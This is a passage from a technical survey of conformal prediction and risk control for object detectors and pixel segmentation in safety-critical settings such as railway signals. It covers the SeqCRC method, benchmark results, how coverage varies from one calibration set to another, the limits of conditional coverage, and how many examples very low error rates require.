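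The team tested the same detectors at α = 0.1, keeping only boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.3. The table gives the stretch (the square root of the growth in area), first for additive margins and then for multiplicative ones.

| Detector | Threshold loss | Box loss | Area loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | No valid margin | No valid margin | No valid margin |
| DETR | No valid margin | No valid margin | No valid margin |
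| DiffusionDet | 9.83 / 9.69 | 3.22 / 2.49 | 1.56 / 1.57 |
| YOLOv5m, further trained | 25.96 / 22.75 | 13.06 / 13.92 | 12.25 / 13.22 |
| DETR, further trained | 7.74 / 10.00 | 3.36 / 2.75 | 2.16 / 2.05 |

No margin could reach the target for YOLOv5m and DETR without further training. When a detector draws no boxes on an image that contains signals, there is nothing to enlarge and the loss stays at 1. With 1,914 calibration images, the losses must total no more than 190.5 to meet the target, so 191 such images make it unattainable.

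Further training made the target attainable for YOLOv5m, but the boxes became too large to be useful. A stretch of 25.96 adds about 352 pixels to every side of a 20 × 40 pixel box, which makes it taller than the 720-pixel-high image. YOLOv5m had the smallest stretch in the box-level test, but this test also counts the signals it missed.

Margins this large arise when the detector finds one signal in an image and misses another. The box around the detected signal then has to grow until it reaches the missed one to satisfy the loss. Andéol and colleagues point out that a slightly stricter target can therefore increase the margin enormously if it requires covering another distant signal. The missed signal then counts as covered, but the detector still has not found it, and a later stage that reads the lamps would receive a crop containing much of the landscape.

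DiffusionDet with the area loss gave the most usable boxes. Its stretch of 1.56 is close to the 1.53 required in the box-level test, but the guarantees differ. Under the box-level guarantee, the box contains the whole signal 90% of the time, but only for detected signals. The area guarantee includes missed signals but allows an average of 10% of the signal area to fall outside the boxes, and that 10% may consist of entire signals.

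Measured losses were mostly close to 10%. The further-trained DETR did worse, with 12% for the box and area losses and 13% for the threshold loss. With 1,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for testing, a gap of two or three points is larger than chance would usually produce, but chance could still explain it.

### Calibrating the confidence threshold too

The fixed score threshold of 0.3 caused part of the problem, since a lower one would have kept more boxes. In 2025, Andéol and colleagues published Sequential Conformal Risk Control (SeqCRC), which calibrates this threshold along with the margins and a third setting that determines the set of possible labels for each box.

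1. The confidence setting λ_cnf decides which boxes to keep. A box stays if its score is at least 1 − λ_cnf, so a larger setting keeps more boxes.
2. The location setting λ_loc is the margin added to every remaining box.
3. The label setting λ_cls decides how many labels to list for each remaining box, using LAC or APS.

Each setting has its own loss and error level. For the confidence step, the team proposes two losses that compare the number of boxes with the number of true objects, regardless of where the boxes are. If an image has five objects and the detector keeps four boxes, the stricter loss is 1 because there are too few boxes, while the milder one is 0.2 because one box in five is missing.

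For the location step, the team uses versions of the three railway losses. The label loss is the share of objects whose true label is missing from the set. Both steps require a rule that matches each true object to its nearest predicted box. Several objects may share one box, so a missed object still has a match if the image contains at least one predicted box.

#### Why there are two threshold estimates

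The location and label steps depend on which boxes survive the confidence step. If an engineer reuses the same calibration images for every step, the ordinary proof of risk control no longer applies. One solution is to use separate images for each step, but this leaves less data for each. SeqCRC instead computes two values of λ_cnf from the same n images:

λ₊ = inf{λ : n/(n+1) · R̃(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α_cnf}

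λ₋ = inf{λ : n/(n+1) · R̃(λ) ≤ α_cnf}

Here R̃(λ) is the maximum of three average losses: the confidence loss, the location loss with the widest possible margin, and the label loss with the largest possible label sets. Taking the maximum of the three losses ensures that the later steps can still reach their targets.

The formula for λ₊ assumes the worst possible loss of 1 on the new image, while the one for λ₋ assumes a loss of 0. With 2,500 images and α_cnf = 0.02, the calibration losses can total at most 49.02 for λ₊ and 50.02 for λ₋. λ₊ and λ₋ are therefore usually close, with slightly fewer boxes kept at λ₋.

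The engineer uses λ₋ when calibrating the margin,

λ_loc = inf{λ : n/(n+1) · R_loc(λ₋, λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α_loc},

and does the same for the labels. The deployed detector uses λ₊. So the engineer sets the margin as if the detector kept slightly fewer boxes than it really will.

The proof compares these values with a hypothetical λ*, which always lies between λ₋ and λ₊ but can be computed only if the losses on the new image are known. It also uses a hypothetical margin, computed from all n + 1 images with λ* as the confidence setting. Since neither λ* nor this margin depends on the order of the images, the new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and its expected location loss at these settings is at most α_loc.

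The real settings are at least as cautious as the hypothetical ones. The deployed detector keeps at least as many boxes as it would with λ*, because λ₊ is no smaller. The real margin is at least as large as the hypothetical one, because the engineer calibrated it with fewer boxes and assumed the worst loss on the new image. Both differences can only reduce the loss. If the engineer had calibrated the margin with λ₊, the extra boxes could have made it smaller than the hypothetical margin, and the comparison would fail.

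#### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem states that the expected location loss on a new image is at most α_loc and the expected label loss at most α_cls, under these conditions:

- The calibration images and the new image are independent draws from one distribution, and the detector is fixed. (The proof itself uses only exchangeability.)
- Every loss lies between 0 and 1 and never increases when any of its settings increases. There is also a technical continuity condition.
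- The location and label losses fall to zero at the most permissive settings.
- α_loc and α_cls are each at least α_cnf + 1/(n+1).

The last condition is needed because an object with no usable box after the confidence step also counts as an error in the later steps. The bound on the confidence loss itself also requires that this loss be at most α_cnf on every image when the threshold is at its lowest.

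The predictions for an image can fail on location, labels or both. The larger of the location and label losses has an expected value of at most α_loc + α_cls, which the team calls the total error level. This limit comes from adding the bounds on the two losses, as in the Bonferroni correction, so it can be conservative.

#### When more boxes make the loss worse

Real detectors often break the condition that losses never increase as the confidence threshold falls. Suppose the matching rule uses both position and label, and it matches a true signal to a well-placed box with an uncertain label. Lowering the threshold may add a badly placed box with the right label. If the rule then matches the signal to the new box, the location loss rises even though the well-placed box is still among the detections.

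SeqCRC restores the guarantee with the correction described earlier, which replaces the loss at each confidence setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more permissive one. Larger corrections lead to larger margins and label sets. The worst jumps in the loss came from boxes with scores near zero, so the team discarded all boxes scoring below 0.001, a limit they chose without looking at the data.

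### The COCO benchmark

Andéol and colleagues tested SeqCRC on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, mainly using a version of the DETR detector. They used 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They set α_cnf to 0.02 and the other two levels to 0.05 each, which together total 0.1, and tried every combination of losses, margin types, label sets and matching rules.

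In the main results, the larger loss averaged between 8.3% and 10.0%, against a target of 10%. DETR kept about 19 boxes per image on average with the milder confidence loss and 26 with the stricter one. The best stretch was 1.06 with the area loss and 1.58 with the box loss. The smallest label sets averaged 1.04 labels.

These best results did not occur together, because the matching rule strongly affects both sizes. For each rule, the table shows the best combination's stretch, then its number of labels per box.

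| Matching rule | Total error level 0.1 | Total error level 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin needed | 1.06 / 44.3 | 1.00 / 23.5 |
| Highest probability for the true label | 15.24 / 1.0 | 8.31 / 0.7 |
| Mixture of these two | 1.40 / 8.7 | 1.04 / 0.9 |
| Generalized IoU (a standard overlap measure) | 29.15 / 46.8 | 24.46 / 34.8 |

Matching by position gives tight boxes but long label lists, because the nearest box may belong to a different kind of object. At a total error level of 0.1, even the mixture gives almost nine labels per box, too many for most uses. Allowing 20% error makes both sizes manageable. The LAC sets average 0.9 labels, so some are empty.

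Many other combinations produced boxes as large as the image or label sets with dozens of entries. The calibration images also come from COCO's validation split, which developers may already have used to choose between versions of a detector. The team acknowledges that this could violate the theorem's assumptions.

#### A repeat of the experiment

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, repeated four of the benchmark's experiments with YOLOv8x, the other detector, using the original code. The larger loss again averaged near its target, at 8.3–10.0%. The number of boxes and the sizes of the label sets were also close to the published ones. But the stretches were smaller in all four experiments, in one case 1.24 instead of 4.54.

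The likely cause is that the original code rescales YOLOv8x's boxes incorrectly when it processes several images together. Processing eight images at a time instead of one cut the detector's average precision from 45.1% to 10.7% and raised the stretch to 4.70, close to the published figure. This last check used only 600 images and one combination of settings, so the explanation is not certain.

If it is correct, the software was putting boxes in the wrong places, and the guarantee still held because calibration widened the margins to compensate. An assessor who looked only at the measured loss would have found nothing wrong. The unusually large margins were the only sign of this error in the conformal results.

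### Too few boxes and too many

The theorem assumes that the detector proposes enough boxes when the threshold is at its lowest. One box per image is enough if several objects can share a match, since that box can be expanded to the size of the image. If each object needs its own box, there must be at least as many boxes as objects. Both conditions can be met even when the detector misses objects. For example, if an image contains five cars and the detector instead draws five boxes around road signs, those boxes satisfy both confidence losses, and the location step then has to widen the margins until the boxes reach the cars.

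Taylor and colleagues used a stricter loss, under which an object counts as found only if a box of the right kind overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5. In their tests on driving images, 11–18% of objects had no such box even when the detector kept every box with a score of at least 0.001. No confidence threshold can bring the miss rate below that level, so reducing it further requires a better detector.

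Lowering the threshold also adds false alarms, and SeqCRC does not limit them. In one benchmark photograph, the detector labels the moon as a kite, and the result still counts as a success because the real objects are covered. Taylor and colleagues measured how many false alarms can accompany a guarantee on misses. They calibrated the threshold separately for each weather condition and allowed the detector to miss an average of 20% of objects. The result was 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image on DAWN, a set of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, and 43 to 117 per image on night photographs from BDD100K. A driver-assistance system could not show a driver that many warnings, so a later stage would have to reject nearly all of them, and that stage would need its own error analysis.

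Adding a limit on false alarms to SeqCRC is difficult because precision (the share of boxes that are correct) can rise and fall repeatedly as the threshold changes. Andéol and colleagues report that their correction for irregular losses generally fails for precision because even the lowest value of the corrected loss is too large.

Newer theory for non-monotone losses may help. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* includes an application to the false discovery rate (the share of marked pixels that are not tumour) in tumour images. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* shows that the expected loss exceeds its target by an amount on the order of √(log(m)/n) when choosing among m settings with n calibration examples. With 100 settings and 2,500 images, this is about 0.04 before any constant factor, almost as large as the location budget of 0.05 in the COCO tests. In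 the same paper's experiments on object detection data, its method gave steadier control than methods that force the loss to be monotone.

Taylor and colleagues suggest letting the user state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. If the answer is ten, the system should keep every box with at least a 1 in 11 chance of being real. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the rule depends on accurate probabilities. In fog, about 17% of the boxes near that cutoff were real, instead of the expected 9%. The rule has no guaranteed miss rate yet, but the team plans to add one.

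### Who chooses the loss?

SeqCRC users must choose the losses, the matching rule and how to divide the error level before seeing the calibration results. In *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol (2024) suggest exploring the options on one calibration set and calibrating the version to be deployed on a second, unused set.

A later stage that reads every lamp needs the box loss, even though the area loss gives smaller margins. An assessor should ask for the definition of the loss along with the error level, because "5% risk" could mean 5% of the objects or 5% of their area.

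The losses also depend on how people labelled the images. In COCO, annotators sometimes marked books one by one and sometimes as a block, and one of them labelled a statue as a person. A detector that reasonably ignores the statue has missed an object according to the labels, and calibration may enlarge every box to compensate.

### Labelling every pixel

Semantic segmentation avoids the problem of missing boxes. The network assigns every pixel a label such as road, car or person, so there is always a prediction to enlarge. At worst, the prediction set for a pixel contains every possible label.

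As part of DEEL, Mossina and colleagues build a label set for each pixel with the LAC rule and set the threshold with conformal risk control. They always keep the highest-scoring label, so no pixel's set is empty.

The number of labels per pixel also depends on the choice of loss. The strictest version counts an image as a failure if even one pixel has a set that lacks the true label. With this version and a 1% error level, most pixels in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, received nearly all 19 labels. A milder version requires the sets to contain the true label for a chosen share of the pixels, such as 95%. The mildest bounds the average share of pixels whose set lacks the true label. The table gives the average number of labels per pixel for this version.

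| Dataset | Possible labels | 10% error | 5% error | 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 | – | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| ADE20K (general scenes) | 150 | 1.36 | 2.47 | 15.29 |
| LoveDA (aerial images) | 7 | 2.65 | 4.07 | 6.35 |

The measured loss was at or below the target in every case. On Cityscapes, the network met the 5% target with one label per pixel, and the 1% target required few additional labels. On the aerial images, a 1% target left more than six of the seven labels on a typical pixel, so the user learns almost nothing except that the network is not good enough for that target.

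The team also turns the number of labels per pixel into a heatmap. Uncertainty usually appears along the edges of objects and on small, distant ones. Large uncertain areas away from the edges suggest that a better model may be possible. Heatmaps from two networks can be compared only after both networks are calibrated to the same error level. Otherwise, the heatmaps reflect how each network spreads its scores rather than how often it is wrong.

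When a loss is averaged over pixels, large objects count more than small ones. In a railway image of 1280 × 720 pixels, two signals measuring 40 × 80 pixels take up 6,400 of the 921,600 pixels. A network could mislabel every pixel of both signals and still have a loss of only 0.7% on that image. Mossina and colleagues describe a weighted loss that gives chosen classes more influence. With all the weight on signals, missing both would give a loss of 100%. They also propose, as future work, guarantees restricted to priority classes such as pedestrians and cyclists.

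## What does the guaranteed error rate average over?

Marginal coverage is an average over both calibration sets and inputs, but a certifier approves one system with one calibration set, and a train driver sees one signal at a time. Conformal risk control has the same limitation, because it bounds a loss averaged over both.

### One calibration set

In the earlier example, 19 calibration images gave a margin of 4.6 m. Another 19 images from the same railway would have given a different margin, perhaps 3.5 m or 6 m, and therefore a different coverage for the finished system.

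The size of this effect does not depend on the network. Suppose an engineer could replace each calibration error by its percentile among all the errors the network would ever make, so that an error larger than 70% of them becomes 0.7. If the examples are independent and no two errors are equal, these percentiles behave like random numbers between 0 and 1. The margin is the k-th smallest calibration error, and its percentile is the share of future errors that it covers. The coverage of one calibrated system is therefore the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta distribution:

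coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

The mean is k/(n+1), as in the original proof. At a mean of 90%, the standard deviation is √(0.09/(n+2)).

| Calibration examples | Position k | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | 42% | 20% |
| 99 | 90 | 3.0 points | 46% | 6% |
| 999 | 900 | 0.95 points | 49% | under 0.001% |

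Nearly half of all systems calibrated this way cover less than 90%, even with plenty of data. Extra data only makes the shortfall smaller.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that users overlook this spread. The guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, which researchers often present as an advantage, but it averages over repeated calibrations with fresh data, whereas a hospital calibrates once and then uses the system on many patients. The team trained a classifier to recognize nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon and calibrated it many times at a 90% target. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly as the Beta law predicts. The threshold is then the largest of the 10 scores, and the chance that all 10 lie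 below the 85th percentile is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. With 200 images, the problem practically disappeared.

Measured coverage also varies because the test set is finite. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) describes the number of covered test points as a binomial count whose success rate follows the Beta distribution. With 1,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for testing, each set contributes a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, and the combined standard deviation is about 1.3 points. A single measured coverage of 88% or 92% is therefore no evidence of a fault in the method.

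### Guarantees for the system that was calibrated

A stronger requirement than good average coverage is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting system has coverage of at least 1 − α. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that if many teams ran the same calibration on their own data, a share of about 1 − δ would get a system that meets the target. Statisticians call such prediction sets tolerance regions, and machine learning researchers call the guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The Bernstein bound on braking distances, described earlier, was of this kind.

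Split conformal prediction can provide this guarantee with a slightly larger margin. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derived the rule and linked it to the classical theory of tolerance regions. Coverage falls below 1 − α only if at least k of the n calibration errors lie below the point that separates the smallest 1 − α of all errors from the rest. The number of errors below that point follows a binomial distribution, so the engineer picks the smallest k for which

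P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

To guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence, an engineer with 99 calibration images has to take the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, which amounts to running the ordinary method at α = 0.05. With 999 images, the engineer takes about the 915th instead of the 900th. With 19 images, even the largest error gives only 86% confidence. The smallest workable calibration set at these levels has 29 images, and rarer failures need far more, as the next section explains. Kladny and colleagues consider such guarantees useful only with very large calibration sets. That may be true in medicine, but a railway with a thousand labelled images can get one by accepting about 1.5 percentage points of extra average coverage.

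Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which lowers α by √(ln(1/δ)/2n). It is easy to check by hand but lowers α more than necessary. With 999 images and 95% confidence, it reduces α from 0.1 to 0.061, when lowering it to about 0.085 would be enough.

Risk-controlling prediction sets extend the idea to other losses, such as the share of a signal's area outside the box. For each possible margin, the engineer computes an upper confidence limit on the true average loss, then chooses the smallest margin for which this limit, and the limit for every larger margin, is at most α. The simplest limit adds the same √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the measured loss. With 999 images, that is 3.9 percentage points, so the measured loss must be at most 6.1% to meet a 10% target, whereas conformal risk control would allow 9.9%. With 99 images, it adds 12.3 points, so even a margin with zero measured loss would miss the target.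 Sharper limits add less, especially when most losses are close to zero.

Learn Then Test drops the requirement that the loss never increase. The engineer lists candidate settings and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its expected loss exceeds α. If the test rejects that hypothesis, the setting is acceptable. With many tests, a bad setting could pass by chance, so a simple version divides δ among the tests. With 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, each would have to pass at the 0.0005 level. The method can tune several settings together and can handle precision, for which the correction in SeqCRC did not work. Andéol and colleagues cite a medical study that used Learn Then Test to control a detector's precision and recall simultaneously. Kladny and colleagues exempt both Learn Then Test and risk-controlling prediction sets from their criticism.

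#### Independence matters more here

Exchangeability is enough to guarantee coverage on average, but not to guarantee it with a stated confidence for a single calibration set. Suppose someone writes 20 errors on cards, shuffles them and deals 19 to set the margin. Before the deal, the last card has a 90% chance of falling within that margin. Once the 19 cards are dealt, the last card is fixed, so coverage given those 19 is either 0% or 100%, even though the cards are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume independent draws from one distribution when they prove results about a single calibration set.

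Real data are often not independent. The 3,414 railway images come from 41 videos, and images from one journey share the same weather, camera and line. Coverage therefore probably varies more than the Beta law predicts for the same number of independent images.

How much coverage can vary from one dataset to another also depends on the conformal method. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a contrived score for which, with probability close to α, the dataset drawn leaves full conformal prediction with no coverage at all. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reported that only split conformal prediction had finite-sample guarantees for a given training set at the time. Later work extends them to full conformal prediction and jackknife+ if the training method is stable, meaning roughly that changing one example hardly changes the model. Proving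 stability for a large neural network would be difficult, which gives a certifier another reason to prefer split conformal prediction.

#### Checking the finished system

A team can also calibrate in the ordinary way and then measure the result on separate data. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), from SNCF, IRT Saint Exupéry and two Toulouse laboratories, do this in a study of deliberately disturbed images, *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. They treat the calibrated system as fixed and use an independent evaluation set to bound its coverage with probability 1 − δ. For undisturbed images, this is a standard calculation. For example, if a system covers 930 of 1,000 new examples, its true coverage is at least about 91.5%, with 95% confidence. This requires another set of labelled images, but the assessor can do it without relying on the developer's calibration.

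### Day and night

Even a system whose overall coverage is exactly 90% can do badly in some conditions. Suppose that 95% of the signals on a route appear in daylight, where the enlarged boxes contain 92% of them. The other 5% appear at night, where the boxes contain only 52%. Overall coverage is

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 87.4% + 2.6% = 90%.

Out of 1,000 signals, the box fails on 76 of the 950 seen by day and 24 of the 50 seen at night. A driver who works nights therefore gets a bad box almost half the time. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the average error rate across day and night, which is 10%.

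More calibration data would not fix the low coverage at night. A million images would bring overall coverage very close to 90% but leave night coverage at about 52%, because day and night images get the same margin. In a test set of 1,000 images, about 24 of the 50 night signals would not be covered, but the problem would show only if someone counted the night signals separately. The overall rate also depends on how many trains run at night, as a later section discusses.

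Conformal prediction researchers have used similar examples for years. Vovk describes a procedure that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both could object to calling its error rate 5%. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of all patients and wrong for everyone under 25. The Airbus speech study had a similar problem with wrongly transcribed words.

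Failures also tend to be concentrated in the hard cases, as they would be for distant signals if the margin were constant. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) points out that prediction sets can reach 90% coverage by covering only the easy cases.

### Why no method can cover every input

Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful procedure can guarantee at least 90% coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution. The result applies to inputs such as camera images, where the chance of seeing exactly the same input twice is essentially zero.

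Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that starts with any image x and any absurd answer y, for example that the signal in the picture is 10 km away.

1. Imagine a second world that is almost identical to the real one. Once in a billion cases, the camera produces exactly the image x and the true distance is y. Otherwise nothing changes.
2. In the second world, anyone who sees exactly x can be sure that the answer is y, because ordinary images never match x exactly. A procedure with 90% coverage for every input must therefore include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time.
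3. An engineer who collects 1,000 calibration images has at most a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the strange case. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, and the procedure has to behave in the same way.
4. So in the real world, too, the set for x must include y about 90% of the time. Making the strange case even rarer removes the "about".

Since y could be any distance, a regression procedure has to include every distance, which makes its interval infinitely long with a probability of at least 1 − α. In classification, each label must be in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α, so a classifier for red, yellow and green signals would return at least 2.7 labels on average at α = 0.1. A program that ignored the image and returned all three colours 90% of the time and nothing otherwise would do equally well.

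The theorem applies even when the real distribution is well-behaved, because a procedure that protects against every possible distribution has to give useless answers on well-behaved ones too. Statisticians can avoid this by making an assumption, for instance that similar images have similar error distributions. They can then get close to conditional coverage as the data grow, but the guarantee is no longer distribution-free, and someone has to justify the assumption.

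#### Every large group

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement: at least 1 − α coverage in every group that contains at least a fraction δ of the inputs. (Here δ is a group size, not a confidence level.) Ordinary conformal prediction can meet this requirement if the engineer lowers the error level to αδ. For example, with α = 5% and δ = 10%, the error level becomes 0.5%. If 0.5% of all prediction sets fail and every failure falls in the same tenth of the inputs, 5% of the sets in that tenth fail.

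For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, the engineer therefore needs 99.5% coverage overall, which usually means very wide intervals. The paper's main theorem is that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. These groups include ones that nobody would think to name, such as the images that the network handles worst. Barber and colleagues suggest choosing a limited family of groups instead, such as patients similar to the one in front of the doctor, though the intervals still have to widen as the family gets richer.

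### Separate margins for chosen groups

If the engineer names the groups in advance, such as day and night, they can sort the calibration images into two sets and apply the conformal rule to each separately. A new night image then gets the night margin. If the images in each set are exchangeable with new ones of the same kind, coverage is at least 1 − α within each group.

The groups can depend on the input, such as the time of day, or on the true answer, such as the colour of the signal. Class-wise LAC, described earlier, groups by the true answer by testing each candidate label against its own threshold. Vovk notes that this lets users control the equivalents of false positives and false negatives, and that each category can have its own error level. In spam filtering, losing a real email usually does more harm than letting through an unwanted one. A railway could accept a 10% error rate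 for green signals and 1% for red ones.

At α = 0.1, nine night images are enough for a finite margin, but the Beta law then applies to those nine images alone.

| Night images | Standard deviation of night coverage | Total images if 5% are taken at night |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 180 |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 1,980 |
| 999 | 0.95 points | 19,980 |

The engineer can avoid the totals in the last column by filming more at night. The group guarantees still hold, because each depends only on images from its own group. But the extra night images would distort a single overall margin, because the calibration data would no longer have the same mix as the route.

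Combining conditions quickly increases the number of groups. Two times of day, four kinds of weather and three ranges of distance make 24 groups, which need 2,376 calibration images at 99 each. The railway team had at most 1,914 images for calibration. Coverage within each group is still an average, so the night margin may be too small for rainy nights unless they form their own group. If a certifier wants confidence in the calibrated system for each group, the engineer must also add the extra margin in each. With 99 night images and α = 0.1, the engineer would take the 95th smallest error.

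Newer methods let the margin vary more smoothly. In a procedure by Isaac Gibbs and colleagues, the user lists features such as darkness, rain and distance, and the method fits a margin that depends on them. It can guarantee coverage for overlapping groups, such as all night images and all images in rain, without splitting the data. The *Trust Scores* method aims for the right coverage at each combination of the classifier's confidence and the true label's position in its ranking. These two quantities identify cases where the classifier is confident and wrong, which is where ordinary prediction sets tend to miss the true label. The method's guarantee is approximate and applies to these two quantities, not to other conditions such as the weather.

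### Is an average any use for a single decision?

Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, has argued that guarantees about averages are a poor basis for decisions. Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) summarizes the argument from Recht's blog and replies to it. Recht objects that decision-makers want coverage for the case at hand, which distribution-free methods cannot give them. He adds that researchers care too much about having a guarantee and too little about interval width, and that acting on a prediction can change the data, which breaks exchangeability. He also thinks that a chance to correct mistakes matters more than good intervals, and writes that "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct" when there are several such chances.

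Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, make the first objection precise for sequential predictions. They describe an algorithm that always predicts either the highest or the lowest possible value, choosing only by how often it has predicted each before. To meet a 90% target, it predicts the highest value about nine times in ten. In the long run, the outcome is below the prediction 90% of the time, even though the algorithm never looks at any data. Perdomo and Recht conclude that this "definitely has nothing to do with uncertainty quantification". They consider guarantees within chosen groups potentially much more meaningful, because this trick cannot satisfy them.

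The example shows that coverage alone is not evidence of a useful prediction. This is less of a problem for the industrial studies, because they also report the size of the boxes. A detector that alternated between boxes as large as the image and no boxes would have a very large average stretch.

A reader of Hullman's article warns that users may assume a set with a single label is right at least 90% of the time, because the system has apparently given the doubtful cases longer lists. Suppose that, of 100 images, 40 get two-label sets that always include the correct label, while 60 get a single label, which is right for 50 of them. Overall coverage is 90%, but the single labels are right only 83% of the time, so a later stage that acts only on them would have an error rate of 17%.

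Hullman accepts the limitations that Recht lists but not his conclusion. Ordinary confidence intervals also describe a procedure rather than a particular case, and people still find them useful. Whether prediction sets help depends on the decision and on what information the user would otherwise have. A doctor shown three possible diagnoses may consider one that a single answer would have left out, and the number of diagnoses gives some idea of the model's uncertainty. She also points out that Recht seems to overlook methods with guarantees for each class or relaxed forms of conditional coverage. In a later article, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), she argues that conformal sets should not be described as individualized uncertainty, but that the method can offer more than an average over calibration sets.

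There is some evidence that the sets help people. Researchers who had run a pre-registered randomized trial replied to Hullman that participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage guarantee. The result supports using longer lists for harder cases, but because both groups had the guarantee, the trial does not test whether the guarantee itself improved their decisions.

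Recht's argument about correcting mistakes depends on the application. A pilot who loses the runway can abandon the landing and try again, and a detector that misplaces a signal in one frame may locate it correctly in the next. But someone has to notice the error, and nothing in the output shows when a box has cut off half a signal. Another reader replied to Hullman that many medical decisions are hard to correct, because the options left after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than the original ones. The same is true of an automatic train that has already passed a red signal.

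Some conformal researchers now start from the decision and ask what kind of coverage it needs. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) deals with choices whose results appear only afterwards, such as which treatment to give. Its method builds a set of possible outcomes for each action, and the user takes the action whose worst listed outcome is best. The paper requires coverage only for the outcome that follows when the user chooses on the basis of these sets. This is a weaker requirement than coverage for the outcome of every possible treatment, or for the outcomes under every possible rule for choosing treatments. The paper criticizes many existing methods for not explaining how to turn uncertainty estimates into decisions. Its own method does explain this, but the coverage is still an average over cases.

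## How low an error rate can calibration data support?

Most of the experiments described so far used error levels between 5% and 30%. The target was 10% for the railway detectors and 30% for the runway detectors, and only a few tests, such as those on pixel labels, went as low as 1%. Critical functions must fail far less often. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) puts railway signalling at safety integrity level 4, the strictest level in European railway standards. A function at that level should have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

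In 2025, the US National Academies similarly compared the best image classifier's error rate on ImageNet, 3.0%, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, one in a billion. They concluded that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close this gap. The comparison is loose because the two rates have different units, but the gap is large whatever units are used.

Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022), in *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, studied one railway example and one automotive example, and found that machine learning fell far short of the safety objectives in both. In the railway example, which Andéol and colleagues later took as their starting point, a program locates a signal, checks the location and reads the signal. Conformal margins help only with locating the signal. If an error at any stage can lead to a wrong reading, the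 three error rates add up, so each has to be well below the target for the whole chain.

Alecu and colleagues then examined five ways to reduce errors: combining different models, monitoring the model in use, letting a classifier decline to answer, conformal prediction, and using several images over time. Networks have improved a great deal since 2022, but a developer also has to demonstrate the low error rate, and a better network does not make that easier.

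### Counting examples

As described earlier, a conformal margin is finite only if

α ≥ 1/(n+1).

With 999 examples, the lowest possible error level is 1 in 1,000. An error level of one in a billion needs 999,999,999 examples.

Those numbers are for the average guarantee. If the engineer wants confidence in the one system they have calibrated, they need about three times as many. Suppose the margin is the largest of n independent errors. By the binomial rule in the previous section, its coverage falls below 1 − α with a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so

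n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α) ≈ 3/α.

| Error level | Examples for a finite margin | Examples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | 999,999 | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 999,999,999 | about 3 billion |

These formulas do not depend on the quality of the network. Even a perfect detector would need 2,995 examples to support a claim of 1 in 1,000, because a detector that fails slightly more often could also plausibly produce a shorter run of successes.

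The railway team had at most 1,914 calibration images. If these were independent, they could support an error level of 1 in 1,915 on average, or about 1 in 640 with 95% confidence. The whole dataset of 3,414 images came from about 60 hours of film. At that rate, one train would have to run nonstop for about 2,000 years to collect a billion images, which people would then have to label.

Using the largest error also makes the margin fragile, because it depends on a single image. If an annotator draws one box in 3,000 around the wrong post, that mistake will probably determine the margin for every signal. The engineer can use the second-largest error instead, but then needs about 4,740 examples to support an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence.

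Guarantees that count missed signals can become unattainable sooner. At α = 0.001, the losses on 1,914 images must total no more than 0.915, so the target cannot be met if even one image has all its signals missed.

### From images to hours

A conformal error rate is a rate per example. If a detector misses a signal in 1 frame out of 1,000 and processes 10 frames a second, it makes an average of 36 misses an hour. That average is correct whether or not the errors are related, but it doesn't determine how they are spread over time. The 36 misses could be isolated frames, each followed a tenth of a second later by a correct detection. They could also be consecutive, causing a single 3.6-second failure, which is long enough for a train to pass a signal. The same average could also come from one 36-second failure every ten hours.

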